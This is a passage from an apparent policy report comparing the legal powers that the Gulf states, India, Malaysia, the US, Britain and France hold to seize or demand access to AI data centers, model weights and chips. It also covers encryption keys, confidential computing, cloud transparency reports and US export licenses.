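Kuwait's telecommunications regulator operates under *Law No. 37 of 2014* (2014), but its operative articles were not found.

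### Malaysia's power over customer equipment

Section 266 of Malaysia's Communications and Multimedia Act of 1998 applies in a public emergency or "in the interest of public safety". The king, or a minister he authorizes, may suspend a license, take temporary control of a licensee's facilities and services, or order the interception of communications. The *Communications and Multimedia (Amendment) Bill* (2024) changed only minor wording in this section.

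Most of these powers depend on a license, and a data center's customers help determine whether it needs one. A local data center that helps a foreign cloud company serve users in Malaysia needs a license, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Licensing Requirement for Cloud Services* (2022), but a data center in Johor that only trained AI models for a lab in California might not need a license.

Section 266 could apply even to an unlicensed data center, because it also lets the government take possession of "any customer equipment". The Act defines this as equipment on the customer's side of the network boundary. A data center is a customer of the carrier that connects it, so its servers fit the definition. The drafters were probably thinking of telephones and modems, and a court might hesitate to apply the phrase to 64,000 GPUs. Still, this is the most direct power over the chips in any of the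 telecommunications laws compared here.

The compensation clause is narrower than this power. It compensates "the person licensed", in an amount that the minister sets after a hearing, so an unlicensed owner of the chips has no clear claim under it. An AI laboratory that only rents computing time is in a weak position here and elsewhere, because it is not a party that these laws compensate. Bahrain's law compensates the licensed operator, Oman's the owner or possessor, and the US Communications Act the owner.

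The amendments strengthened the everyday powers. Most of them took effect on 11 February 2025, according to AmCham Malaysia's *Amendments to the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 Come into Force* (2025). Under the bill, a licensee that ignores a written notice to help enforce the law or preserve national security faces a fine of up to 1 million ringgit (about $250,000) and possibly up to three years in prison. The bill also protects licensees from civil and criminal liability when they cooperate in good faith, so a laboratory might be unable to sue its operator for handing over data. A further power, which lets police demand stored communications data by written notice, was deferred.

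Prosecutors can already authorize interception without a judge in security cases, as a survey of Malaysia by the Global Network Initiative (2017) explains.

### What the United States could take

The nearest American equivalent is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, codified as section 606 in govinfo's *Title 47—Telecommunications*. If the president proclaims a war or threat of war involving the United States, he may close any facility for wire communication, remove its equipment, or let a government department use or control it. He has a similar power over radio stations in any proclaimed national emergency.

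It is unclear whether an AI data center is a facility for wire communication, just as it is unclear whether one is a network under India's definition. The Act's definition includes apparatus and services "incidental to" transmission, which fits a carrier's switches much better than a training cluster.

Section 706 is unusually specific about compensation. The president decides what amount is just and asks Congress to appropriate it. An owner who rejects the amount receives 75% of it and can sue for the rest of what they believe they are owed. If the president certified $400 million for six months' use of the hypothetical 200-megawatt hall, an owner who rejected that amount would receive $300 million. The hall's GPUs would have earned about $560 million in that time at the illustrative price used earlier, so the owner could sue for the other $260 million. The section provides no compensation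 if the government merely closes the hall, so the owner would have to rely on the Fifth Amendment's protection of property.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is more likely to affect an AI company because it doesn't require a war. It lets the president make companies accept defense orders and complete them before other work, and allocate materials, services and facilities. The government could thus pay to have its own computing jobs run ahead of a laboratory's, while the operator stayed in charge. The Act originally also allowed requisition, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. Most of the remaining powers need periodic renewal, and one term ended on 30 September 2025, so an operator that received an order would first need to check the latest extension.

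Foreign-owned data centers in the United States are more exposed to government powers. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can declare a national emergency over a threat from abroad and then freeze property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. An Emirati company could lose the use of a computing cluster it owned in Texas, and the statute provides no compensation.

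### Britain and France can requisition almost anything

Part 2 of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act lets the government make emergency regulations that do almost anything an act of Parliament could do. They can allow the requisition, confiscation or destruction of property, with or without compensation. Ministers can make the regulations only if they consider them necessary, urgent and proportionate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones.

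The option to pay nothing is limited because the regulations cannot amend the Human Rights Act, which protects the property of companies as well as people. The European Court of Human Rights accepts uncompensated takings only in exceptional circumstances. Governments have never used Part 2, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so no court has tested how much these protections would help the owner of a data center.

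Britain's telecommunications powers are narrower, but they don't depend on an emergency. Under section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, a minister can direct the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend a provider's services on grounds of national security or public safety. WAM (2010), the UAE's state news agency, noted in comparing the two countries' laws that the suspension can be indefinite and that Ofcom hears the provider only afterward. Ofcom can also make the provider compensate its customers. A 2021 law lets the government direct providers of public networks and services to remove or restrict equipment from suppliers it considers a security risk, but this power doesn't cover a private AI hall.

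The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 reaches further. Its definition of a telecommunications operator is broad enough to cover many cloud companies. Ministers can secretly order an operator to take steps for national security, or to maintain the ability to remove encryption that the operator applied. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve the order.

The British government classed data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024, but this created no new legal powers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, was drafted to regulate large data centers and let ministers give security directions to regulated companies.

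France has the widest requisition power of the eight. Since a 2023 reform, the cabinet can by decree requisition any person, company, goods or services needed to counter a present or foreseeable threat to activities essential to the nation, the population or the country's territory. The power applies whether or not a data center counts as a network or chips count as movable property. Officials could requisition the building, the processors, the engineers or half of the computing time. The measure must be proportionate and end when the need does. Compensation covers direct and certain material loss, which may exclude much of the profit a GPU owner would have made.

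France also allows intelligence agencies to intercept communications without a court order. The prime minister authorizes the interception after an independent commission gives its opinion. If the prime minister overrides an unfavorable opinion, the case goes to the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, which has 24 hours to rule. A 2023 reform also lets the national cybersecurity agency place threat-detection devices in data center operators' systems.

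### Are the Gulf's powers unusually broad?

In August 2010, during the dispute over BlackBerry's encrypted messages, the UAE argued that its powers were similar to those of the United States and Britain. WAM, its state news agency, published a comparison pointing out that American and British regulators could also suspend licenses and require help with surveillance. It cited the security agreements that US agencies demand from foreign-owned telecommunications companies. These typically require the company to keep infrastructure in the United States, guarantee access for US law enforcement, and withhold certain data from foreign governments unless the US approves.

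The laws on seizure largely support the UAE's argument. The Emirati martial law covers buildings and movable property, but the French power also covers services, and neither Britain nor France limits requisition to wartime. Bahrain requires a formal declaration before it can requisition a network, whereas Malaysia and India can act for public safety. Bahrain also promises compensation for any damage, which as written is more generous than the British or French rule. It is harder to find an equivalent elsewhere to the Saudi king's power to take urgent measures, because that power has no stated limits on duration or content.

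The argument is weaker on access. WAM is right that the United States also makes carriers build interception into their networks, but the American statute requires a carrier employee to activate each interception under a court order or other lawful authorization. That differs sharply from the direct access reported in Qatar. Bahrain's Article 78 does not specify who controls the connection. Oman generally requires a court order, but makes an exception for breaches of public order or morals, which officials could apply broadly.

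US law also protects foreigners less than Americans. Under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, agencies can make US companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual court order, although a special court reviews the program each year. In April 2024, Congress extended this duty to service providers with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, a description that fits many data centers. That version of the law had a two-year term, so whether it still applies depends on renewal. While it applies, a Saudi bank that stores files in Virginia faces some of the same risks as an American laboratory that stores files in Riyadh.

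### Courts, legislatures and publicity

At least for requisition and takeover, the institutions around a government's powers explain more of the difference between countries than the wording of those powers does. Courts provide the strongest evidence. When President Truman seized the US steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. In France, a judge hearing urgent cases can suspend a requisition within 48 hours if it is a serious and plainly unlawful interference with a fundamental freedom, such as the right to property.

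An owner in the UAE or Saudi Arabia would probably first have to overcome the act-of-sovereignty argument. Compensation won three years later would be much less useful to a laboratory than getting its cluster back within a week.

Strong emergency powers also exist outside the Gulf. Malaysia has elections and an established court system, yet a certificate signed by the king is conclusive proof that a public emergency exists. An owner could still argue that officials had exceeded their powers under section 266, but not that there was no emergency.

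Legislatures are a less reliable check. Kuwait's constitution gives its National Assembly a vote on whether martial law continues, but the emir dissolved the assembly in May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Malaysia's Parliament did not sit for most of the 2021 COVID-19 emergency, when an ordinance let the government take temporary possession of buildings and movable property. In the United States, section 706 lets Congress end the wartime power over wire facilities by a resolution that does not need the president's signature. That provision may no longer work, because the Supreme Court struck down a similar kind of legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

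A government with a parliamentary majority can also get new powers quickly. In April 2025, Britain's Parliament passed a law in one day that let ministers direct steel companies and take control of their assets if the companies refused. Parliament can also cancel a right to compensation retroactively. In 1964, the House of Lords held that Burmah Oil was entitled to payment for installations that British forces had destroyed in the Second World War, and a 1965 act removed that right.

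The countries differ in how openly they seize property, but much less in how openly they demand data. France publishes its requisition decrees, and British ministers must lay emergency regulations before Parliament, but both countries usually keep access orders secret. The British government did not reveal until 2015 that it had used directions under a 1984 act to collect telephone records in bulk. However, in April 2025, a British tribunal refused to keep secret the bare details of Apple's challenge to an order under the 2016 act.

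Moving from Bahrain to France would therefore give the tenant of the 200-megawatt hall a better chance of finding out about a requisition and getting a judge to stop it. The government would still have power over the tenant's chips, and the tenant still might not learn of an access order.

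## What can an access order reach inside an AI data center?

An access order can usually get officials the operator's records about a tenant. Whether it can also get them a usable copy of the tenant's AI model depends mainly on who holds the decryption keys and whether the model is running. If the tenant keeps its keys abroad, a copy of the stored model file is useless. But the model's weights must be decrypted for the chips to run it, and research from 2025 and 2026 shows that someone with physical access to the machines can defeat the main protection for the weights while the model runs.

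### Who receives the order and who risks punishment

If prosecutors wanted a US laboratory's files from the hypothetical 200-megawatt hall, they would normally serve the order on the US operator's local company. That local presence matters legally as well as practically. According to Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*, the company answers valid demands from governments in countries where it is located.

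The operator's lawyers, who may be abroad, would then check the order. Microsoft rejects demands that are unsigned, too broad or outside the agency's jurisdiction. If officials want a business customer's data, Microsoft tries to send them to the customer, and it notifies the customer unless the law forbids this. Google also advises governments to approach its cloud customers first. An AI laboratory would generally welcome being approached directly, because it could fight the order itself and may have no employees in the country for officials to arrest.

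The operator's local employees can face prison under India's IT Act or the UAE's martial law if they refuse to help the authorities. A policy set at the company's US headquarters gives them little protection.

Operators can reduce this pressure by giving local staff less access. AWS explains in *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* that many of its core systems give its own operators no technical means of reaching customer data. An engineer in Riyadh could then truthfully tell a prosecutor that they have no way to reach the files. The engineers who design and update those systems might be able to create a way, but most of them work in other countries.

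### Five kinds of data

Officials may want several kinds of information from the same hall, and encryption protects some much better than others.

| Data | What it could include | Who can normally produce it | Does a key held by the tenant protect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Contracts, bills, contact details, number of GPUs rented | The operator's office staff | No |
| Traffic data | Times, network addresses, volumes sent | The operator and the network carrier | No |
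| Stored content | Training data, users' prompts, saved answers | The operator, if it can decrypt the files | Yes |
| Running workloads | Prompts, answers and calculations in memory | Whoever controls the software or the machine | Only with further protection |
| Model weights | The trained model | The operator, if it can decrypt the file or read the memory | Yes in storage, but not by itself while the model runs |

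The operator needs readable customer records to send bills, and network equipment needs addresses to deliver data. Both could reveal a good deal about the laboratory's business, though neither would give officials the model. For example, a large transfer into the hall might show when a new model arrived, and regular connections might identify the companies that use it.

Stored content is more sensitive because it can include what users typed into a chatbot. A loosely worded order for this content could also do unintended harm. If police investigating one user demanded every file in the laboratory's account, the operator might have to hand over the model weights too.

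The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up about a terabyte. They would fit on a single drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second network link could carry them out of the building in about 13 minutes. Officials would still need the decryption key to use them.

### Who holds the keys

Most customers let the cloud company keep their encryption keys. Microsoft stores them by default and notes that even its largest customers usually prefer this, because losing a key means losing the data. Microsoft does not give its encryption keys to any government, but it can comply with an order for content by decrypting the file and handing over the readable version.

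A tenant can instead manage its own keys. It can keep them in the cloud company's key-management system in a way that prevents the company from reading them, an option AWS offers. It can also keep them on its own equipment, perhaps in California, and send a key to the data center only when a machine needs it. This second option gives the tenant more control in a crisis because it can stop sending keys if officials enter the building. However, machines that have already decrypted the model could continue to run it until someone shut them down.

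With the keys in California, the operator can hand over only encrypted files, and an order sent to the laboratory would be hard to enforce. The host government could still threaten to suspend the service, the kind of threat central to a dispute that began in 2010 over BlackBerry phones.

### The BlackBerry dispute

Research In Motion, the Canadian maker of BlackBerry phones, carried users' encrypted messages through its own network and servers abroad. On 25 July 2010, the UAE's telecommunications regulator complained that BlackBerry was the only device in the country that immediately sent its data offshore under a foreign company's management. Two days later the regulator denied any plan to stop the service, according to Gulf News' *A brief timeline of the popular Blackberry service in the UAE*. On 1 August it announced that it would suspend BlackBerry messaging, e-mail and web browsing from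 11 October.

The regulator said the services let people act "without any legal accountability", Emirates 24/7 reported. It wanted RIM to comply with rules the UAE had introduced in 2007, according to RUSI's *Controlling cyberspace*. A ban would have affected about 500,000 local users as well as visitors (Associated Press' *UAE, BlackBerry resolve dispute, averting ban* (2010)).

Saudi Arabia moved faster, announcing a suspension from 6 August, as DW's *BlackBerry blocked* (2010) reported. Some users lost the Messenger service for a few hours that day, but the regulator then let it continue during negotiations. Press reports at the time described tests of servers inside the kingdom, but neither side published the terms.

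India gave RIM until the end of August to offer a solution. Otherwise, the government would block BlackBerry e-mail and leave users with calls and web browsing, according to the Dutch magazine Computable. India then extended the deadline several times.

The access RIM could offer depended on which service a customer used. Business customers who ran a BlackBerry Enterprise Server created their own keys and held the only copies. RIM said it had no master key or back door, according to BetaNews' *RIM* (2010). Consumers had much weaker protection because their phones all used the same global key, and Canadian police had a copy as early as 2010, according to ITBusiness.ca's *BlackBerry CEO reassures customers of device’s security in wake of RCMP reveal*.

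RIM told its customers that it would help carriers provide lawful access on four conditions. Access had to stay within each country's laws and judicial oversight, governments could demand no more from RIM than from its competitors, and RIM would not change the enterprise server's security. IntoMobile printed these three conditions. The fourth was that RIM would make no special deals with individual countries.

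The UAE dropped its threat on 8 October 2010, three days before the deadline. Its regulator declared the services compliant and thanked RIM for its cooperation, according to WAM's *All Blackberry services in the UAE to continue to operate as normal* (2010). Index on Censorship (2010) reported that RIM refused to give specifics.

More is public about the outcome in India. In early 2011, RIM offered a way to intercept consumer messages, and it later set up equipment in Mumbai. In July 2013, the company, by then called BlackBerry, said that carriers' access to its consumer services met the government's standard but did not extend to the enterprise server.

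The dispute is fairly good evidence that keys held by customers can protect messages even under heavy government pressure. India negotiated for three years, with a credible threat to close a large market, and is still not publicly known to have obtained access to enterprise messages. The evidence from the Gulf is weaker because RIM may have made secret concessions there, such as agreeing to provide traffic data, which does not require a customer's key.

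### Confidential computing and physical access

RIM could deliver its business customers' messages without reading them. An AI data center has to compute with the model's weights and the prompts, which normally leaves both exposed in the machines' memory. Confidential computing is meant to protect them there.

With confidential computing, the hardware encrypts a tenant's memory using keys that the operator's software never has. On recent Nvidia systems this protection extends to the GPUs and the links between them, so it covers weights, prompts and answers while the model runs, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. The hardware also produces a signed report on the software it has loaded. The laboratory can check this report, a step called attestation, before it releases its own keys.

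Attestation is useful against an operator acting under a secret order. If local staff installed software that copied the weights, the attestation report should differ from what the laboratory expected, and the laboratory could withhold its keys. An official who had only the operator's administrator accounts probably could not obtain the weights.

An official who has the machine has a better chance of defeating this protection. *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025 by researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech, showed that a person with physical access to a server can extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's versions. According to SecurityWeek, the stolen keys can also undermine Nvidia's version and let the attacker run AI workloads without protection. A laboratory could then receive a convincing but false report that the machine is protected, and send it the keys to the model.

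The manufacturers don't dispute the result. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the attack exposed encrypted data and says the company plans no fix, because its product was never meant to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) also treats physical attacks as out of scope. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes that Nvidia's protection doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks on the GPU either. Software updates won't remove the underlying weakness, because it lies in how the processor encrypts memory. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a fix would require hardware changes.

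*TEE Anchor* also observes that tightly guarded data centers resist these attacks better, because the attacker has to reach the machine. This is much less reassuring against a host government that controls the landlord or has requisitioned the building than against a thief, since the guards may then take orders from the government seeking the keys.

Still, stealing a leading AI model would be much harder than a laboratory demonstration. Officials would need specialists and time with the machines, and the operator might notice that servers had gone offline. No public case was found of a government doing this to a working AI cluster. Even so, for an AI company choosing which models to run abroad, confidential computing is better treated as protection against the operator's staff than against a state that controls the building.

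### When US law forbids disclosure

A US operator that obeys a host government's order may break US law. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that provide communication, storage or computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications, except in listed circumstances, which do not normally include a foreign government's order. The Act generally allows companies to give customer records and traffic data to a foreign government.

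Foreign officials can ask the US government for help instead. Under the traditional process, the Justice Department and a US court must approve each request before it reaches the company. Microsoft calls the process lengthy and bureaucratic.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets the United States make agreements under which foreign authorities can send orders about serious crimes directly to US companies. The bar on disclosure does not apply to those orders. Before making an agreement, the US government must decide that the other country's laws adequately protect privacy and civil liberties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*.

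The UAE, Saudi Arabia and India do not appear to have a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* (Daskal, 2026) reports that only Britain and Australia had one in March 2026, and that talks with Canada and the European Union had stalled. In May 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources* listed no agreement or negotiations with any of the three hosts, and no later announcement was found.

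They would also have trouble qualifying. According to Justice Department guidance that AWS quotes, foreign orders must target specific people or accounts and be subject to review by an independent authority, such as a judge. India and the UAE both allow access orders that no judge has approved.

Even a host government with a CLOUD Act agreement could not easily use it to get a US laboratory's weights. Orders under an agreement may not intentionally target US persons, as a U.S. Department of Justice FAQ explains, and the Act counts a company incorporated in the United States as a US person. However, the limits on agreements are not always firm in practice. Daskal notes that Britain used its agreement to support a decryption demand against Apple, although the Act bars agreements from creating new duties to decrypt.

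### Are model weights "communications"?

We found no court decision on whether the Stored Communications Act protects model weights, but the argument that it does is reasonably strong for an ordinary public cloud. The Act treats almost any electronic transfer of data as a communication. It protects both the material a customer sends to a computing service for storage or processing and the material the service creates by processing it. Weights that the laboratory uploads count as material sent by a customer, and weights that it trains in the data hall from its own uploaded data arguably count as material created by the service.

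It is less clear whether the Act covers the hypothetical hall, because it applies to services offered "to the public" and the operator may have built the hall for a single tenant under a negotiated contract. In *Andersen Consulting v. UOP* (1998), a US district court held that a company did not serve the public when it let a contractor use its internal e-mail system. An operator that sells similar computing to anyone could try to distinguish that case, but might not succeed. The Act's wording also fits poorly if the laboratory delivered the weights on physical drives, because the protected material must arrive electronically.

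It is also unclear whether the Act applies outside the United States. AWS maintains that it protects data stored both inside and outside the country. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), a federal appeals court held that the Act protects foreigners' emails on American servers, but did not decide whether it applies to data stored abroad. If the operator's local subsidiary controls the data and has no US business of its own, the subsidiary could argue that the Act does not bind it.

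The laboratory can also give up the protection by accident, because the Act lets a provider disclose content with the customer's consent. A clause that allows the operator to answer "lawful requests from any government" might count as consent. Laboratories should exclude orders for weights from such clauses.

Even where the US bar applies, the operator may face harsher penalties for refusing the host government than for violating the bar. A customer can sue the operator for damages in the United States, but the host government may be able to arrest its staff or close its business. The bar gives the operator a good reason to object and ask for time, but it is unlikely to decide the outcome of a serious confrontation.

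US demands for data can also conflict with host-country rules, such as Saudi Arabia's draft cloud controls, because the CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand data that a US operator stores in the Gulf. Foreign governments dislike this power. On 23 November 2026, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to counter their concerns, according to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026).

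### What cloud companies publish about these orders

Published figures suggest that governments rarely obtain business customers' content through the large cloud companies. Microsoft received 27,412 law-enforcement requests about consumer accounts in the second half of 2025, but only 190 about enterprise customers. It disclosed content in 45 of the enterprise cases, of which 31 involved US law enforcement and 14 involved all other governments.

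By Microsoft's count, none of its disclosures to police in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and India in those six months included content that a commercial, public-sector or educational customer kept on Azure, its cloud computing service.

Amazon's best-known figure covers only disclosures to the US government. AWS has disclosed no enterprise or government content stored outside the United States to that government since it began reporting the number in 2020. A tenant in Abu Dhabi cannot use this figure to judge disclosures to the UAE. The latest country breakdown found for Amazon as a whole covers the second half of 2020, when it processed 27,664 requests. The summary in GRC World Forums names six countries and groups the remaining 9.1% of requests under "others", which would include any from the three host countries.

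Kieran Maynard's *Google User Data Requests* shows that Google publishes figures on user data requests by country and legal process, and reports those for cloud customers separately. We found no current Google figures for the UAE, Saudi Arabia or India.

Oracle is due to help operate Stargate UAE, so it matters more here than its size in the cloud market suggests. Oracle (2026) counted 93 requests between October 2025 and March 2026 and answered 75 of them at least in part. It attributed 52 of the requests to "Europe, Middle East, and Africa", which doesn't show how many, if any, came from the UAE.

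The AI laboratory Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also received two government requests for content in the second half of 2025 and provided data in both cases. It defines content as material such as prompts and responses, so these figures would not show whether a government had asked for model weights.

A larger gap in all these reports is that a company can count only the demands it receives. If an agency monitors the carrier's network, asks a state-owned landlord for access or removes a server, the cloud company may have nothing to report. Secrecy laws can also limit what a company discloses about the demands it does receive. Britain, for example, lets Microsoft publish the number of requests under its surveillance law only in bands of 500 and after a six-month delay.

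Request counts are also a poor measure of severity, since one order could cover an entire model. The Gulf's largest planned AI clusters were not yet running in 2025, so the low counts mostly reflect demands for e-mail and office files.

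## Do license conditions restrain the host government?

License conditions bind companies, and they restrain a host government only if it fears losing what the companies bring, such as the next shipment of chips. The host's own operating licenses mostly add to its powers. A US export license can give an operator a legal reason to refuse to hand over chips to the host government. But since July 2026, the United States has not required a license to transfer advanced chips to a UAE government agency, so an operator in Abu Dhabi has lost that reason, while one in Riyadh still has it.

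### Operating licenses

The host government writes the operating license, so most of the duties fall on the company. No operating license, land lease or concession for a large Gulf AI campus appears to be public. The closest published equivalents are telecommunications licenses, such as India's standard Unified License, which many carriers signed before the 2026 rules. It requires the carrier to give security agencies access to its facilities. Under the license, the government can change the terms or suspend the license in the public interest or for the security of the state, and it accepts no liability for the carrier's losses from a suspension.

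India's Unified License is a contract, so a carrier can hold the government to its wording. Under the Telecommunications Act of 2023, the terms of new authorizations come from rules, which the government can amend without the carrier's agreement. Carriers objected to this change in 2024 because it made their terms less certain.

A licensed operator that refuses a security direction will often breach its license too. Officials can then also use the license to pressure the operator, for example through precautionary suspension in Saudi Arabia.

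An AI data hall may not need a telecommunications license in the UAE or India. If it doesn't, these license duties don't apply to it, and its lease and any investment agreement with the government matter more.

### Leases and promises not to change the law

Long-term contracts for mines, pipelines and power plants often include a stabilization clause, which protects the investor against later changes in the law. A freezing clause keeps the project under the law in force at signature. An economic-balance clause lets the state change the law but requires it to compensate the investor for the resulting losses.

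Neither kind of stabilization clause would offer much protection against the UAE's 2009 martial-law legislation. A clause that froze Emirati law as it stood in 2026 would leave the existing power to seize facilities in place. Stabilization clauses would be more useful in Saudi Arabia or India, where the government might need a new royal order or ordinance to seize the chips.

Even a broad promise may secure only compensation. In its concession with Aminoil, an American oil company, Kuwait promised not to annul the agreement by legislation. It nationalized the company's operations anyway in 1977. In 1982, arbitrators held that the promise did not rule out nationalization with compensation, because a state can give up such a serious power only expressly and for a limited period. They awarded Aminoil about $180 million. An AI company that wants protection from temporary requisition should therefore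 seek a clause that names requisition.

A contract's protection also depends on who signs it. Leases commonly promise the tenant undisturbed use of the premises, but if G42 made that promise, it would bind G42 and not the UAE's defense ministry. If soldiers occupied the data hall, G42 might even claim, as landlord, that the seizure excused its own failure to perform.

A lease can still move some of the loss to the landlord. The operator could negotiate a right to stop paying rent during a seizure, recover prepaid rent and leave after a fixed period. At the illustrative rent of $20 million a month used earlier, not paying rent for six months would save the operator $120 million, about a fifth of the GPU revenue it would lose.

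### How a US export license binds a company

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced chips. Its rules, *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, limit a license to the items, uses and parties described in the application, and a condition can narrow it further. The exporter must tell the consignee, the company that receives the chips, which conditions apply to it. Some licenses also require the exporter to get a written acknowledgment, according to the copy of the regulations on the Chan Robles law website. A company in Abu Dhabi can therefore take on US conditions without dealing directly with the Commerce Department.

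US export controls continue to apply after delivery. A change of user or use within the same country counts as an "in-country transfer" and can require its own license. A requisition would normally be such a change, because the state would replace the operator as the user.

Companies have strong reasons to comply. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and civil penalties, which don't require intent, can reach twice the value of the transaction. If the hall's roughly 64,000 GPUs cost an illustrative $40,000 each, they would be worth about $2.56 billion, and the maximum civil penalty would be about $5.12 billion. Commerce can also cut a company off from US technology. It can revoke licenses without warning, and *Export Administration Regulations*, an older notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security, explains that it can do so for foreign-policy reasons even if nobody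 has broken the rules.

License conditions do not bind the host government as a sovereign. The host is usually not a party to the license, US courts generally cannot judge a foreign state's sovereign acts, and US officials have no power to enforce a condition inside a data center in the UAE. A judge in Abu Dhabi would apply Emirati law to the requisition.

If the host government orders a company to breach its license conditions, the company risks punishment by the host for refusing or by the United States for complying. The US Commerce Department would probably be lenient with an operator whose staff gave way to soldiers, but it might be much less lenient with one that signed over the servers without telling the US government.

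If Commerce would otherwise reject an export application, it can ask the State Department to seek assurances from the host government about how the chips will be used. Commerce also considers whether the host government prevents US officials from checking the recipient.

### The 2024 data-center authorization

*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), a rule published in the Federal Register in October 2024, made host-government assurances part of a standing US program. The program lets the Commerce Department approve a data center operator in advance, so suppliers don't need a separate license for each shipment. An applicant's "national government" must give the United States assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the technology. The rule doesn't prescribe the wording of these assurances or require a promise not to requisition the site, so a host government could give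 them and keep all its emergency powers.

The operator accepts much more specific duties:

- It may use the chips only at its own facility in an authorized location, and may transfer them within the country only to another of its approved sites.
- It must report twice a year on its chip inventory, its customers and how they use the computing power.
- It must let US officials carry out on-site reviews.
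- Its approval letter may also require particular security measures, bar certain people from the site and limit the computing power it sells to some customers.

A requisition would disrupt almost all of these conditions at once. Officials would displace the approved user, US inspectors might be unable to enter, and the operator could no longer report reliably on what the chips were doing. Commerce could then suspend or revoke the authorization, which would stop further shipments under it but not recover the chips.

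### The November 2025 approvals

In November 2025, Commerce approved exports of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors to G42 and Humain. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, Just Security, 2026) describes this as enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country. At the ratio in Humain's own expansion plan, 100 megawatts would hold about 32,000 GPUs, so the approval was probably for 35,000 processors per company.

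The approvals imposed "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The licenses do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether Commerce planned for a takeover by the host government. According to Just Security, Commerce reportedly released the chips only after pressing the UAE to honor its investment pledges. By July 2026, only a "first batch" had reached G42.

### The July 2026 rule on the UAE

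On 10 July 2026, the United States moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the export category that includes many of its close allies. The rule appeared four days later as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Advanced chips still generally need a license for the UAE, but not if the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list:

| Approved for license-free chips | Limits |
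|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the defense ministry and armed forces | Excludes state-owned companies and the agencies' contractors and grantees |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless Commerce gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No end date |

Commerce expects G42 and Core42 to become US companies by the April deadline. If they don't, they must apply to stay on the list. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, still needs licenses, but Commerce intends to look favorably on applications involving it. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce secretary must decide within 30 days.

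An AI laboratory that rents chips remotely never takes delivery of them, so it may not be an "end user" under the rule. If it is, an operator on the list could still need a license to serve a laboratory that isn't on it. An unlisted laboratory should find out from Commerce whether a license is needed before it starts using the operator's chips.

Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) describes the rule's broader effect as making more license exceptions available, in contrast to press reports of license-free trade. Restrictions on dangerous end uses and particular users remain. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises companies to continue checking sanctions, end users and end uses, and to keep records. But unlike the 2024 authorization, the rule does not require on-site inspections or twice-yearly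 customer reports for the license-free chips.

Commerce justified the change by pointing to the UAE's value as a partner. It cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, the UAE's own export controls, and the country's help against Iran, including during the 2026 US military campaign. Commerce also has an export-control officer in the UAE. Freifeld (2026) noted in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the rule would also create revenue opportunities for US technology companies. Commerce did not discuss the UAE's emergency powers in its published reasons.

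The license conditions on G42's existing chips have probably lapsed, although the July rule has no clause on earlier licenses. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *SNAP-R FAQs*, conditions stop applying to a validated user's items once a change in the control list removes their license requirement. Section 748.15(h) of the 2024 rule takes the same approach for data centers but leaves companies liable for earlier violations. Just Security also treats the limits in the earlier UAE licenses as no longer in force.

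Some doubt remains because the July rule kept the license requirement for the UAE and exempted only certain recipients. If G42's exemption expires in April 2027, Commerce might argue that the old conditions apply again, but neither the FAQ nor the rule provides for that. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) recommends that exporters check whether existing licensed shipments can move to a license exception.

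### Saudi Arabia, India and the November 2026 rule

Saudi Arabia is still in Country Group D:4, so advanced chips sent there need a license. No later rule appears to have given it the UAE's treatment, and the conditions on Humain's 2025 approval should still apply. India has been in Group A:5 since 2018 and, unlike the UAE, has no approved list for chips. Most recipients in India can get advanced chips without a license, so a data hall in Visakhapatnam would normally have no US license conditions.

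Companies headquartered in China need a license for chips delivered anywhere, including to their foreign offices, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). They could still rent chips remotely. Since a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS had treated computing power supplied over a network as outside its export rules, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

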